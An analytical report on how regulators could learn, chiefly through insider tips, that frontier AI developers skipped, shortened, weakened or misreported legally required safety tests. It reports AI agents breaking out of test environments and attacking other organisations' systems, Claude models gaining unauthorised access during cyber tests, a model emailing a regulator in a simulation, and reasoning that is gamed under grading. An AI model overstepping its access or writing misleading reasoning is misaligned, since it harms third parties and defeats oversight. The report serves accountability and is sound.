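# Whistleblower tips as a way for regulators to detect deficient AI safety testing

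## What AI testing laws require and how an assessment can fall short

Companies that train the most capable AI models test them before release to learn whether a model could escape its developer's control, or help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. This testing was voluntary for years, but laws in California and the European Union now require the largest of these companies, the frontier developers, to assess such dangers and report on the results. A similar law in New York takes effect on January 1, 2027. The developer still designs the tests, runs most of them and writes the report, so regulators depend heavily on the developer to learn whether a test took place as described.

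A deficient assessment is a legally required or publicly promised safety test that a developer skipped, cut short, weakened or misreported. A detection channel is a way a regulator might first learn of one, such as document review, an audit, an inspection, a confession by the company, visible harm after release or a tip. A tip is information about a suspected violation that a person gives to an authority able to act on it, so leaks to newspapers and public warnings don't count. Tips come from insiders, meaning current or former employees, contractors and outside evaluators who have non-public knowledge of how a developer tested a model.

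### From the decision to test to the published report

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten weeks. Its published safety policy lists biological weapons among the risks the company monitors and sets a threshold for them. If the model can give substantial help to a person with basic scientific training, the company will add safeguards before release. The safety team chooses tests relevant to this threshold. One might be a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions that human experts have already answered, so the team can compare the model's score with theirs.

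Engineers then prepare the model for testing. The customer version refuses dangerous requests, so a low score could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refused to answer. Testers therefore prefer a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and give it the software tools and repeated attempts that a determined user would have. An outside evaluator may run separate tests over the same weeks. Managers review the scores, decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and choose safeguards. On release day the company publishes a system card, a long document about the model in which all the work on biology may fill a few pages.

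### What the three laws demand

California's SB 53 was the first such law in the United States. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's client alert, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and that it would take effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's public database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its models against those thresholds, uses outside evaluators and weighs the results before it deploys a model or uses it extensively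 in-house.

Reporting duties follow from the framework. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. About every three months, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

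None of these provisions requires developers to run a specific test. SB 53 mostly requires a company to follow its own framework, so a violation often means breaking a commitment the company wrote itself. Skipping biology tests is unlawful if the framework commits the company to running them before every major release, but it may not break any rule if the framework only commits the company to considering them. The company can also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it, so the published framework may differ for a few weeks from the one staff are following.

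There is a case for drafting the law this way. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, point out that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, and that the companies hold much of the expertise. As they describe the law, developers are trusted to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. Checking is the harder part, since developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, provided they describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates how much a redaction can remove. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to the developer Anthropic for this voluntary review and could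 freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

SB 53's incident reports don't fill the gap either. Most reportable events involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. When OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the state said the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

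Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to test them, regardless of the providers' own policies. They must use state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A Code of Practice gives the details. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the code's signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

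The Code is the most useful of these documents for judging whether a test was good enough. It calls for evaluators to have adequate computing power, staff and access to the model, which may include access to a version with minimal guardrails. It recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. Signatories should also bring in independent outside evaluators for a new model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Words such as "adequate" and "recommended" leave room for argument, but an evaluator who got six days can at least compare that with the recommended twenty.

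New York's RAISE Act reached its final form on March 27, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), repeats most of SB 53's definitions, its framework duty and its ban on false statements, but not its whistleblower clauses. It requires frameworks to describe the company's practices "in detail" and shortens SB 53's deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and may add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York can require more information than developers volunteer. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, checked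 in November 2026, still lists January 1, 2027 as the starting date. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | SB 53 (California) | AI Act (EU) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings a model under the law | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who can seek or impose fines for deficient testing | State Attorney General, through a civil suit | European Commission, whose AI Office supervises developers | State Attorney General, through a civil suit |
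| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Article 101 of the AI Act sets the European ceiling of 3% of turnover, and it also allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the ceiling is $600 million. The maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.005% of that turnover, although a prosecutor might count several violations in one case.

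### The compute threshold

All three laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for how dangerous the model might be. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas the model's capabilities become clear only afterwards. But the proxy becomes less reliable as better methods let companies reach the same capability with less compute.

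On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward, which now accounts for much of a model's skill) or other material modification, so a figure for the original run alone would not show whether those models fall outside the law. But backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes these later stages. If that is right, most of the year's Claude models fall below the statute's threshold.

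SB 53 would still apply to Anthropic. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold, and "most" suggests that some Claude models exceeded it. But the duties to maintain a framework and publish assessments apply only to frontier models. A company may therefore have to report its tests on one model but not on a similarly capable model trained with less compute, though it may test that model and publish the results voluntarily. It would be difficult to argue that a framework expressly covering smaller models binds the company for those models too, because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk refers only to frontier models. RAISE uses the same threshold and the same method of counting. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers many of the Claude models that fall below SB 53's, though Kaplan's statement gives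 no minimum for their compute.

Regulators face a further difficulty because outsiders cannot readily tell which models the law covers. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. In a comment under backslashN's post, the forum member Vladimir_Nesov lowered his earlier guess of about 3 × 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. So perhaps only insiders know whether a model had to be tested. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and to consider whether people outside the company could verify that a model meets it. Changing the definition would still take a new law.

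### Four ways an assessment falls short

Suppose that, some months after release, the developer of the imaginary model with the ten-week schedule finishes an upgrade and ships it without repeating the biology tests, saying the changes are minor. The company has skipped a test if its own rules required one. SB 53 requires the framework to explain how the company decides whether a modification is substantial enough for new disclosures, so the dispute would be about whether the company followed its own criterion. An internal chart showing a jump in biology scores would be strong evidence on that question.

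A test that is cut short leaves less evidence. Suppose an outside evaluator was due to have four weeks with a model, but the developer brings the release forward because of a competitor's launch, and the evaluator gets six working days. The developer truthfully reports in the system card that an outside organisation tested the model. In Europe, six days is far below what the Code of Practice recommends. In California, the shortfall matters only if the developer promised a period of testing in its framework or if the card misleads readers about the testing.

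A weakened test is run on schedule and its results are reported accurately, but the conditions lower the score. For example, if testers receive the customer version of the model instead of the helpful-only version, it refuses most of the questions and scores well below the threshold. Withholding tools, or allowing one attempt where a real attacker would make fifty, also lowers the score. This kind of deficiency is hard to find in documents and the hardest to define. No team can try every method of drawing out a model's abilities, and competent testers disagree about how much effort is enough. A disappointed employee may see sabotage where a manager sees an ordinary limit on time and money.

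Misreporting means describing a test falsely or misleadingly, however well or badly the test was run. For example, a model might cross the threshold in two runs out of five while the system card gives only the average, which is below the threshold. SB 53 requires summaries, so an omission is not automatically a violation. The Attorney General would have to show that the omission made the statement materially misleading, and the developer could reply that it acted reasonably and in good faith. Even so, misreporting may often be the easiest violation to prove. A developer that cuts a test on a frontier model short and then describes it as complete has made a false statement, and the ban on false statements applies even if the developer's framework promised no particular length of test.

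### Promises that no statute backs

Developers have also made safety commitments outside these laws. The most prominent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. A company that breaks one of these commitments may not violate any law, unless it also breaks general rules against deceiving customers or investors. If an insider reported the breach, there might be no authority with the power to penalise it.

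A voluntary promise can gain legal force indirectly. A large frontier developer that copies its commitments under the Accord into its SB 53 framework must comply with them. The developer may also break California law by falsely claiming to have kept a commitment on managing catastrophic risk from its frontier models, even if breaking the commitment was lawful.

California officials want to rely less on companies' voluntary commitments. In November 2026, a state report written with expert advice recommended that California set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January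 (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). In New York, a May 2026 bill would set minimum standards for developers' frameworks (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

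## Who can see a deficient test, and how hidden misconduct is usually found

Outsiders can most easily notice a deficiency when a report is missing. If a company releases a frontier model without the risk summary that SB 53 requires, they can complain to the Attorney General, at least where they can tell that the law covers the model. A system card with no biology section is just as easy to notice if the company's framework promised biology tests. Once the company publishes something plausible, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the testing was deficient. For example, if the card for the imaginary model reports a score below the threshold on the troubleshooting questions, they can't tell from that result whether the testers used the helpful-only version or the customer version.

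The table below lists what each detection channel could reveal about the four kinds of deficiency. Outside audits and inspections share a row because they would turn up much the same evidence. An independent firm examines the developer's records in an audit, while government officials do so under legal powers in an inspection.

| Channel | Skipped test | Test cut short | Weakened test | Misreported test |
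|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | A promised result is missing | Noticeable only if the documents give dates | Seldom noticeable | Noticeable only if two documents conflict |
| Outside audit or inspection | The company has no records of a run | Logs show the hours | Settings are on file, but experts may disagree about them | Raw scores differ from the published ones |
| Self-report | Plausible after an oversight | Plausible, as a caveat in the system card | Unlikely if managers see an ordinary limit on time and money | Plausible, as a correction of an honest error |
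| Visible harm, or outsiders' tests after release | May expose a danger that nobody measured | May expose an ability that testers had no time to find | May expose an ability that the test scored too low | May contradict the published result |
| Insider | People who planned the tests | Evaluators and project managers | Engineers who set up the model | Anyone who saw both the scores and the report |

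Audits and inspections do well in every column because the evidence is usually in the developer's files. But someone has to know which files matter, because a developer tests many versions of a model in many ways, and a run with too few attempts can pass for routine exploration. Some of the most important facts may not be in the files. For example, a manager might tell the team in a meeting to use the customer version because the other one would delay the release. That remark could defeat a later claim that the company acted in good faith, but only the people in the meeting would know about it.

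Companies can also report themselves. If an engineer discovers a wrong setting after release, the company may well rerun the test and publish a correction, but managers who deliberately chose the easier test have a strong reason to keep quiet. Visible harm is also an unreliable signal, because a careful test can miss a danger and a company can skip the tests on a model that turns out to be harmless. Most deficient assessments may never cause harm that a regulator could trace back to them.

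That leaves some deficiencies that only insiders are likely to notice unprompted, such as a weakened test or a flattering average of uneven results. Deficiencies are even harder for outsiders to notice when a company uses a model only in-house, because outsiders cannot try the model and the developer's summaries of those risks go to the state, not the public. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states could check each other's compliance with AI rules, lists the people who would know that a developer had made a false declaration about a model. They include the researchers and engineers who did the work, the managers and officials who ordered or coordinated the violation, and any specialists who rigged the technical checks.

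### What studies of corporate fraud found

There are too few known AI cases to measure which channel works best, so the closest evidence comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from 2,171 shareholder class actions, reasoning that lawyers file one after almost any serious fraud at a listed company. They kept only companies with at least $750 million in assets and dropped suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, since many of those were probably frivolous. The frauds are called "alleged" because the remaining cases settled without a verdict.

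For each case, the researchers read roughly 800 news articles to identify who set events in motion. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the media celebrated.

They then excluded the cases that the company's own management or board had exposed, which left 152. Employees exposed 17% of these, slightly more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, and auditors about 10%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, exposed 7%. The employees' share may be too low, because some journalists could have had a secret source inside the company.

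Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern partly by the effort needed to discover a fraud. An employee may come across one during ordinary work, whereas a lawyer or an SEC official has to search for it. In the study's statistical model, groups without inside access were 15 percentage points less likely to have exposed a given fraud, although this difference disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to the frauds with the largest fines and settlements.

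Money also seems to matter. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies often bill the government, and under the False Claims Act a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The researchers checked other explanations and found that employees in regulated industries generally were no more likely to expose fraud, and that the healthcare effect remained after accounting for the number of management layers in each industry's companies. The prospect of an award also didn't seem to encourage weak claims, since the proportion of frivolous suits was lower in healthcare than elsewhere.

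I'd be wary of the exact size of that gap, though.

The percentages imply only about 20 healthcare cases, so a different outcome in two or three of them would have changed the result noticeably. Healthcare may also differ from other industries in unmeasured ways.

Tips play a larger part in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). The association asked investigators to describe the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025, and received 2,402 usable responses. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. External audits uncovered 3% at most, although 83% of the victims had outside auditors for their accounts. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all cases.

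The 43% figure doesn't apply to AI testing. The survey covers fraud against the employer, such as theft or taking bribes, which the employer usually wants to stop. Many of its "tips" went to a supervisor or a company hotline rather than to an authority. When a developer weakens a safety test, the company itself may benefit, and the supervisor who hears the complaint may have given the order. Customers and suppliers, who provided about a third of the tips, can spot a false invoice but don't see a biology test. The frauds studied by Dyck and colleagues are a closer match because in those cases the company was misleading outsiders.

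Tips can also come late. In the ACFE survey, the typical fraud uncovered by a tip had lasted 12 months, compared with 7 months for fraud caught by automated monitoring. A year after a deficient test, the developer may already have replaced the model.

### The frauds that nobody found

Both studies cover only frauds that came to light. The 43% of known frauds that tips uncovered could therefore be a small fraction of all frauds. Collections of famous cases have the same problem. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers, at least 90% of them insiders, but includes only well-known people whose reports succeeded.

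*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) later estimated how much fraud stays hidden, using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal as a natural experiment. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and investors and journalists examined them with unusual suspicion. These companies had previously looked no more prone to fraud than others. If the extra scrutiny exposed three times as many existing frauds per company as normal, then at most a third of frauds normally come to light. The study's best estimate was about one third.

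Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of the share of frauds that employees expose. Employees exposed 27 of the 216 frauds in the earlier study, or one in eight. If those 216 were a third of the real total, employees exposed about 4% of all frauds. That is far below 43%, but no other outside group did better, so it is no reason to prefer another channel.

A channel's share of known cases also depends on what else the regulator does. Suppose a regulator with no inspectors learns of ten violations in a year, nine of them from tips. If it then hires inspectors who find another thirty, the share from tips falls from 90% to less than 25%, even though insiders report as often as before. Similarly, Dyck and colleagues report that auditors' share of exposed frauds rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, when a new professional standard gave auditors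 more responsibility for finding fraud. In AI, where few outsiders can examine a developer's records, tips could easily account for most known violations even if insiders rarely report anything.

Auditors have their own reasons to stay silent about fraud. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors at companies where someone else exposed it. Outside evaluators of AI models have a similar reason to stay silent if they need the developer's permission to test its next model.

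### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Outsiders caught one of the best-known cases of cheating on a regulatory test. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), engineers at West Virginia University, tested three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, under a contract from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. One Volkswagen exceeded the US limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The government's own checks had missed the problem. The US Department of Justice later announced that Volkswagen had agreed to plead guilty to using software that circumvented the US test, and to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

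The project cost about $69,000, and the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), acknowledged in slides that serendipity played a major role. Some people at Volkswagen already understood what the engineers had found. A manager who dealt with US regulators wrote to a colleague on the day he learned of the study, "It should first be decided whether we are honest", according to the US complaint quoted by Automotive Fleet.

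The engineers succeeded because they could test the same cars that customers drove and compare the emissions with a numerical limit. Researchers can likewise probe a released AI model, and dangerous answers that the system card ruled out would be a good reason to investigate. But they normally get the customer version, which is trained to refuse dangerous requests, so they cannot repeat the test that the developer was supposed to run. The Volkswagen comparison fits models with downloadable weights better, because outsiders can retrain those models to stop refusing.

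### How many witnesses does it take?

Suppose n people know about a deficient test and each independently has a probability p of reporting it. The probability that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one tip is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, the chance of a tip is 40% with ten people and 14% with three. Nobody has measured p for AI developers, so these figures are illustrations.

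Only people who know enough to recognise a deficient test can report it, and they may be far fewer than the people who worked on the model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. A whole safety team might notice that the biology tests never took place, while perhaps three engineers know that the testers received the wrong version of the model. Weakened tests, which are the hardest to find in documents, may therefore also have the fewest witnesses.

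The formula also assumes that each person decides independently, but colleagues share the same managers, hear the same warnings from lawyers and remember what happened to the last person who complained. If each witness has a 10% chance of reporting at half of all companies, and everyone at the other half is too frightened to report, the average chance is still 5%, but extra witnesses help much less than the formula implies.

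| Chance of at least one tip | 3 witnesses | 10 witnesses | 50 witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each independently has a 1% chance of reporting | 3% | 10% | 39% |
| Each independently has a 5% chance of reporting | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% chance at half of companies, none at the other half | 14% | 33% | 50% |

Witnesses may also wait for each other to report, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Each wants the violation to come out but would prefer that someone else face the consequences of reporting it. Suppose the personal harm from reporting is half as large as the value each witness places on exposure. If they all reason alike, each reports with a probability that makes reporting and waiting equally attractive, which happens when there is a 50% chance that all the others will stay silent. The chance of at least one report is then 75% with two witnesses but 54% with ten, because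 each person relies more on the rest. Real colleagues can talk to each other and report together, so the model is probably too pessimistic for close-knit teams.

Companies can reduce n by dividing up the work, often for legitimate security reasons. The engineer who sets up the model may never read the final report, and the person who writes the report may never see the settings. A dozen people could then each hold part of the evidence without any of them knowing there was a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially check the parts of their employer's declarations that concern their own work, so that they can spot a mismatch. They also suggest having relevant staff regularly visit the verifier's office, so that a person with something to report would not stand out. They concede that a company with enough secrecy and loyal staff might still get everyone involved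 to lie.

Automation further reduces n, the number of witnesses. An AI agent could prepare the model, run the questions, score the answers and draft the summary while one engineer supervises. In the simple formula, going from ten witnesses to one cuts the chance of a tip from 40% to 5%. Some people would still have to approve the release. Agents can also leave detailed logs, so an auditor might find more evidence than before, provided the developer keeps the logs and someone has the right to read them.

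### Could AI systems report misconduct themselves?

If AI agents run the tests, they could in principle report the deficient ones. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train automated engineers to report violations and refuse to help with them. People could remove that training, but they would then be potential witnesses themselves. Models have already reported suspected misconduct in experiments. Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh* describes a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, told to act boldly on its values, found signs of fraud in a fictional drug company's trial data and emailed the US Food and Drug Administration. The model had permissions that ordinary users don't give it. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue for building reporting into AI systems but acknowledge serious objections. Developers have little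 incentive to pay for a feature that exposes them, attackers could exploit the reporting channel, and a system that informs on its users threatens their privacy. It is also legally unclear who would be liable for a wrongful report. Slavkovik and colleagues propose authorised channels and screening to limit false reports and manipulation. Reports would normally go to the company's compliance staff first, and to an outside auditor or regulator in urgent cases or if that fails. Reporting internally first would be a problem if senior managers had ordered the weak test. A developer prepared to weaken a test might also disable the reporting, and a model that often works in simulations may be unable to tell whether a violation is real. For now, a regulator would do better to treat such a report as an automated alarm that needs checking than as witness testimony.

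## How shortcomings in AI safety testing have come to light

Between 2023 and 2026, at least nine allegations or admissions of deficient safety testing became public in enough detail to identify the developer and the fault. Four came from insiders who spoke to journalists, two from evaluators who published with the developer's permission, two from readers of public documents, and one from a developer that disclosed its own mistake. No public record shows that any of the nine began with a tip to a regulator.

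### Insiders who went to journalists

In the earliest case, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022. The two companies had a joint safety board to approve such trials. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told a New York Times columnist that Microsoft had gone ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft first replied that the trials had not used OpenAI's models. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that some of the trials had, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Kokotajlo had heard about the trials from others at OpenAI, so an official might have given his account little weight, but it was more accurate than Microsoft's first reply. His account came about eighteen months after the trials, when GPT-4 had been on sale for over a year.

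OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, anonymous employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. Similar accusations have since reached the courts. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven suits in California claiming that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). In June 2026 Florida sued the company, accusing it of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Both descriptions come from the plaintiffs'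 side, and the suits are about harm to the chatbot's users rather than biology or hacking tests.

By April 2025, insiders were describing the same time pressure on newer models. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases from AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, summarises their account. They said that evaluations of OpenAI's flagship models had gone from months to days, and that testers had worked on earlier versions than the ones released. They recalled that testers had once found some dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month testing period. OpenAI said at the time that automation had made its testing faster.

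Both accounts could be true. A computer can run a fixed set of questions overnight, but people need weeks to work out how to get a model to show an unfamiliar ability. Only someone who knew which tests the company had dropped could tell a regulator whether the shorter schedule left anything out.

The fourth case became public in September 2026. Two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say no extra security measures followed. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. OpenAI says it is committed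 to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

This is the only one of the four cases where California's SB 53 was probably in force when the employees complained, so it comes closest to showing what a tip might have achieved. A regulator that heard about the emails in time could have asked OpenAI how it supervised its tests. Its power to demand a change would have depended on what OpenAI had promised or published about its monitoring. The employees instead complained to executives who wanted the models released on time, and the public learned of the emails after the breakout.

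### What outsiders found in published documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card, although it had promised governments that it would publish safety information about its major models. Outsiders soon noticed that the card was missing, but they could not tell whether Google had skipped any tests. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model and that the card would follow. It published a short card about three weeks later, and critics complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise.

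In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release. If that is right, the company broke its own framework, and therefore SB 53, about five weeks after the law took effect.

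OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards apply only when a model also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to operate independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked this ability, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

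Whether the allegation about safeguards is correct depends on a test. Outsiders found a plausible conflict between two published documents within about a week of the release, far sooner than journalists learned of the Bing story. But they couldn't check how demanding the proxy tests were or whether any of the internal experts had disagreed. An employee who had seen the results could have told the Attorney General both. A tip might therefore be most useful when someone else has already raised the suspicion and the regulator lacks one fact.

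### Evaluators who saw more than the public

Anthropic publishes long risk reports that argue for an estimate of how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them with access to non-public material. The February 2026 report rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. In a May 2026 post, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public version. METR (2026) had earlier had a similar exchange with Anthropic over a separate report on sabotage by the same model, reviewing the version dated February 11 and then a revised one received on March 3.

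Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, drew two more reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the risk that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had read the internal version, and examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

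People who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. This is a documented case in which someone with access reached a different view from the one the public text supported. The difference does not make the report unlawful, and METR did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule. California could in principle ask for the unredacted text, but an official would first need a reason to do so.

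In the second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to the company's criteria since February. Competent people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a tip that a company "ignored its threshold" may turn out to be a difference of opinion about evidence. An investigator would want to know which version of the threshold applied at the time and what staff wrote about it then.

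METR's evaluators count as insiders, but they publish on terms the developer has agreed to. Anthropic had the right to veto the misalignment review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after the company's feedback but kept all their conclusions.

Other evaluators have less time and less access. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers complain that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Researchers often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." These testers named no company, so their complaints are not among the nine cases. In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed a law that sets up a state framework for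 certifying independent evaluators, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### What a developer disclosed about itself

The ninth case comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of test runs, and announced them on July 30.

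That search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found them in August only because it was assembling material to share with METR, an outside body. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review turned up nothing else of similar severity.

Anthropic has admitted to other lapses that affect safety more broadly. In its August report, it disclosed a gap in a safeguard rather than in a test: for eleven months it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other items from the same report, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive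 resources. Another item, which bears directly on testing, is that Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training. Safety testers often read this reasoning for signs of bad intent, but a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reassuring text, which makes the tests less informative.

Anthropic deserves some credit for these embarrassing admissions, but they seem to describe engineering mistakes that someone noticed later. None of the nine cases began with a developer announcing that its managers had knowingly shortened or weakened a test.

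### OpenAI's agent incidents

In 2026 OpenAI's agents repeatedly got into, or tried to get into, other organisations' systems. These incidents are useful evidence about detection because it is often possible to trace who disclosed them first. They don't prove that any safety test was deficient, since a model can escape from a carefully designed test.

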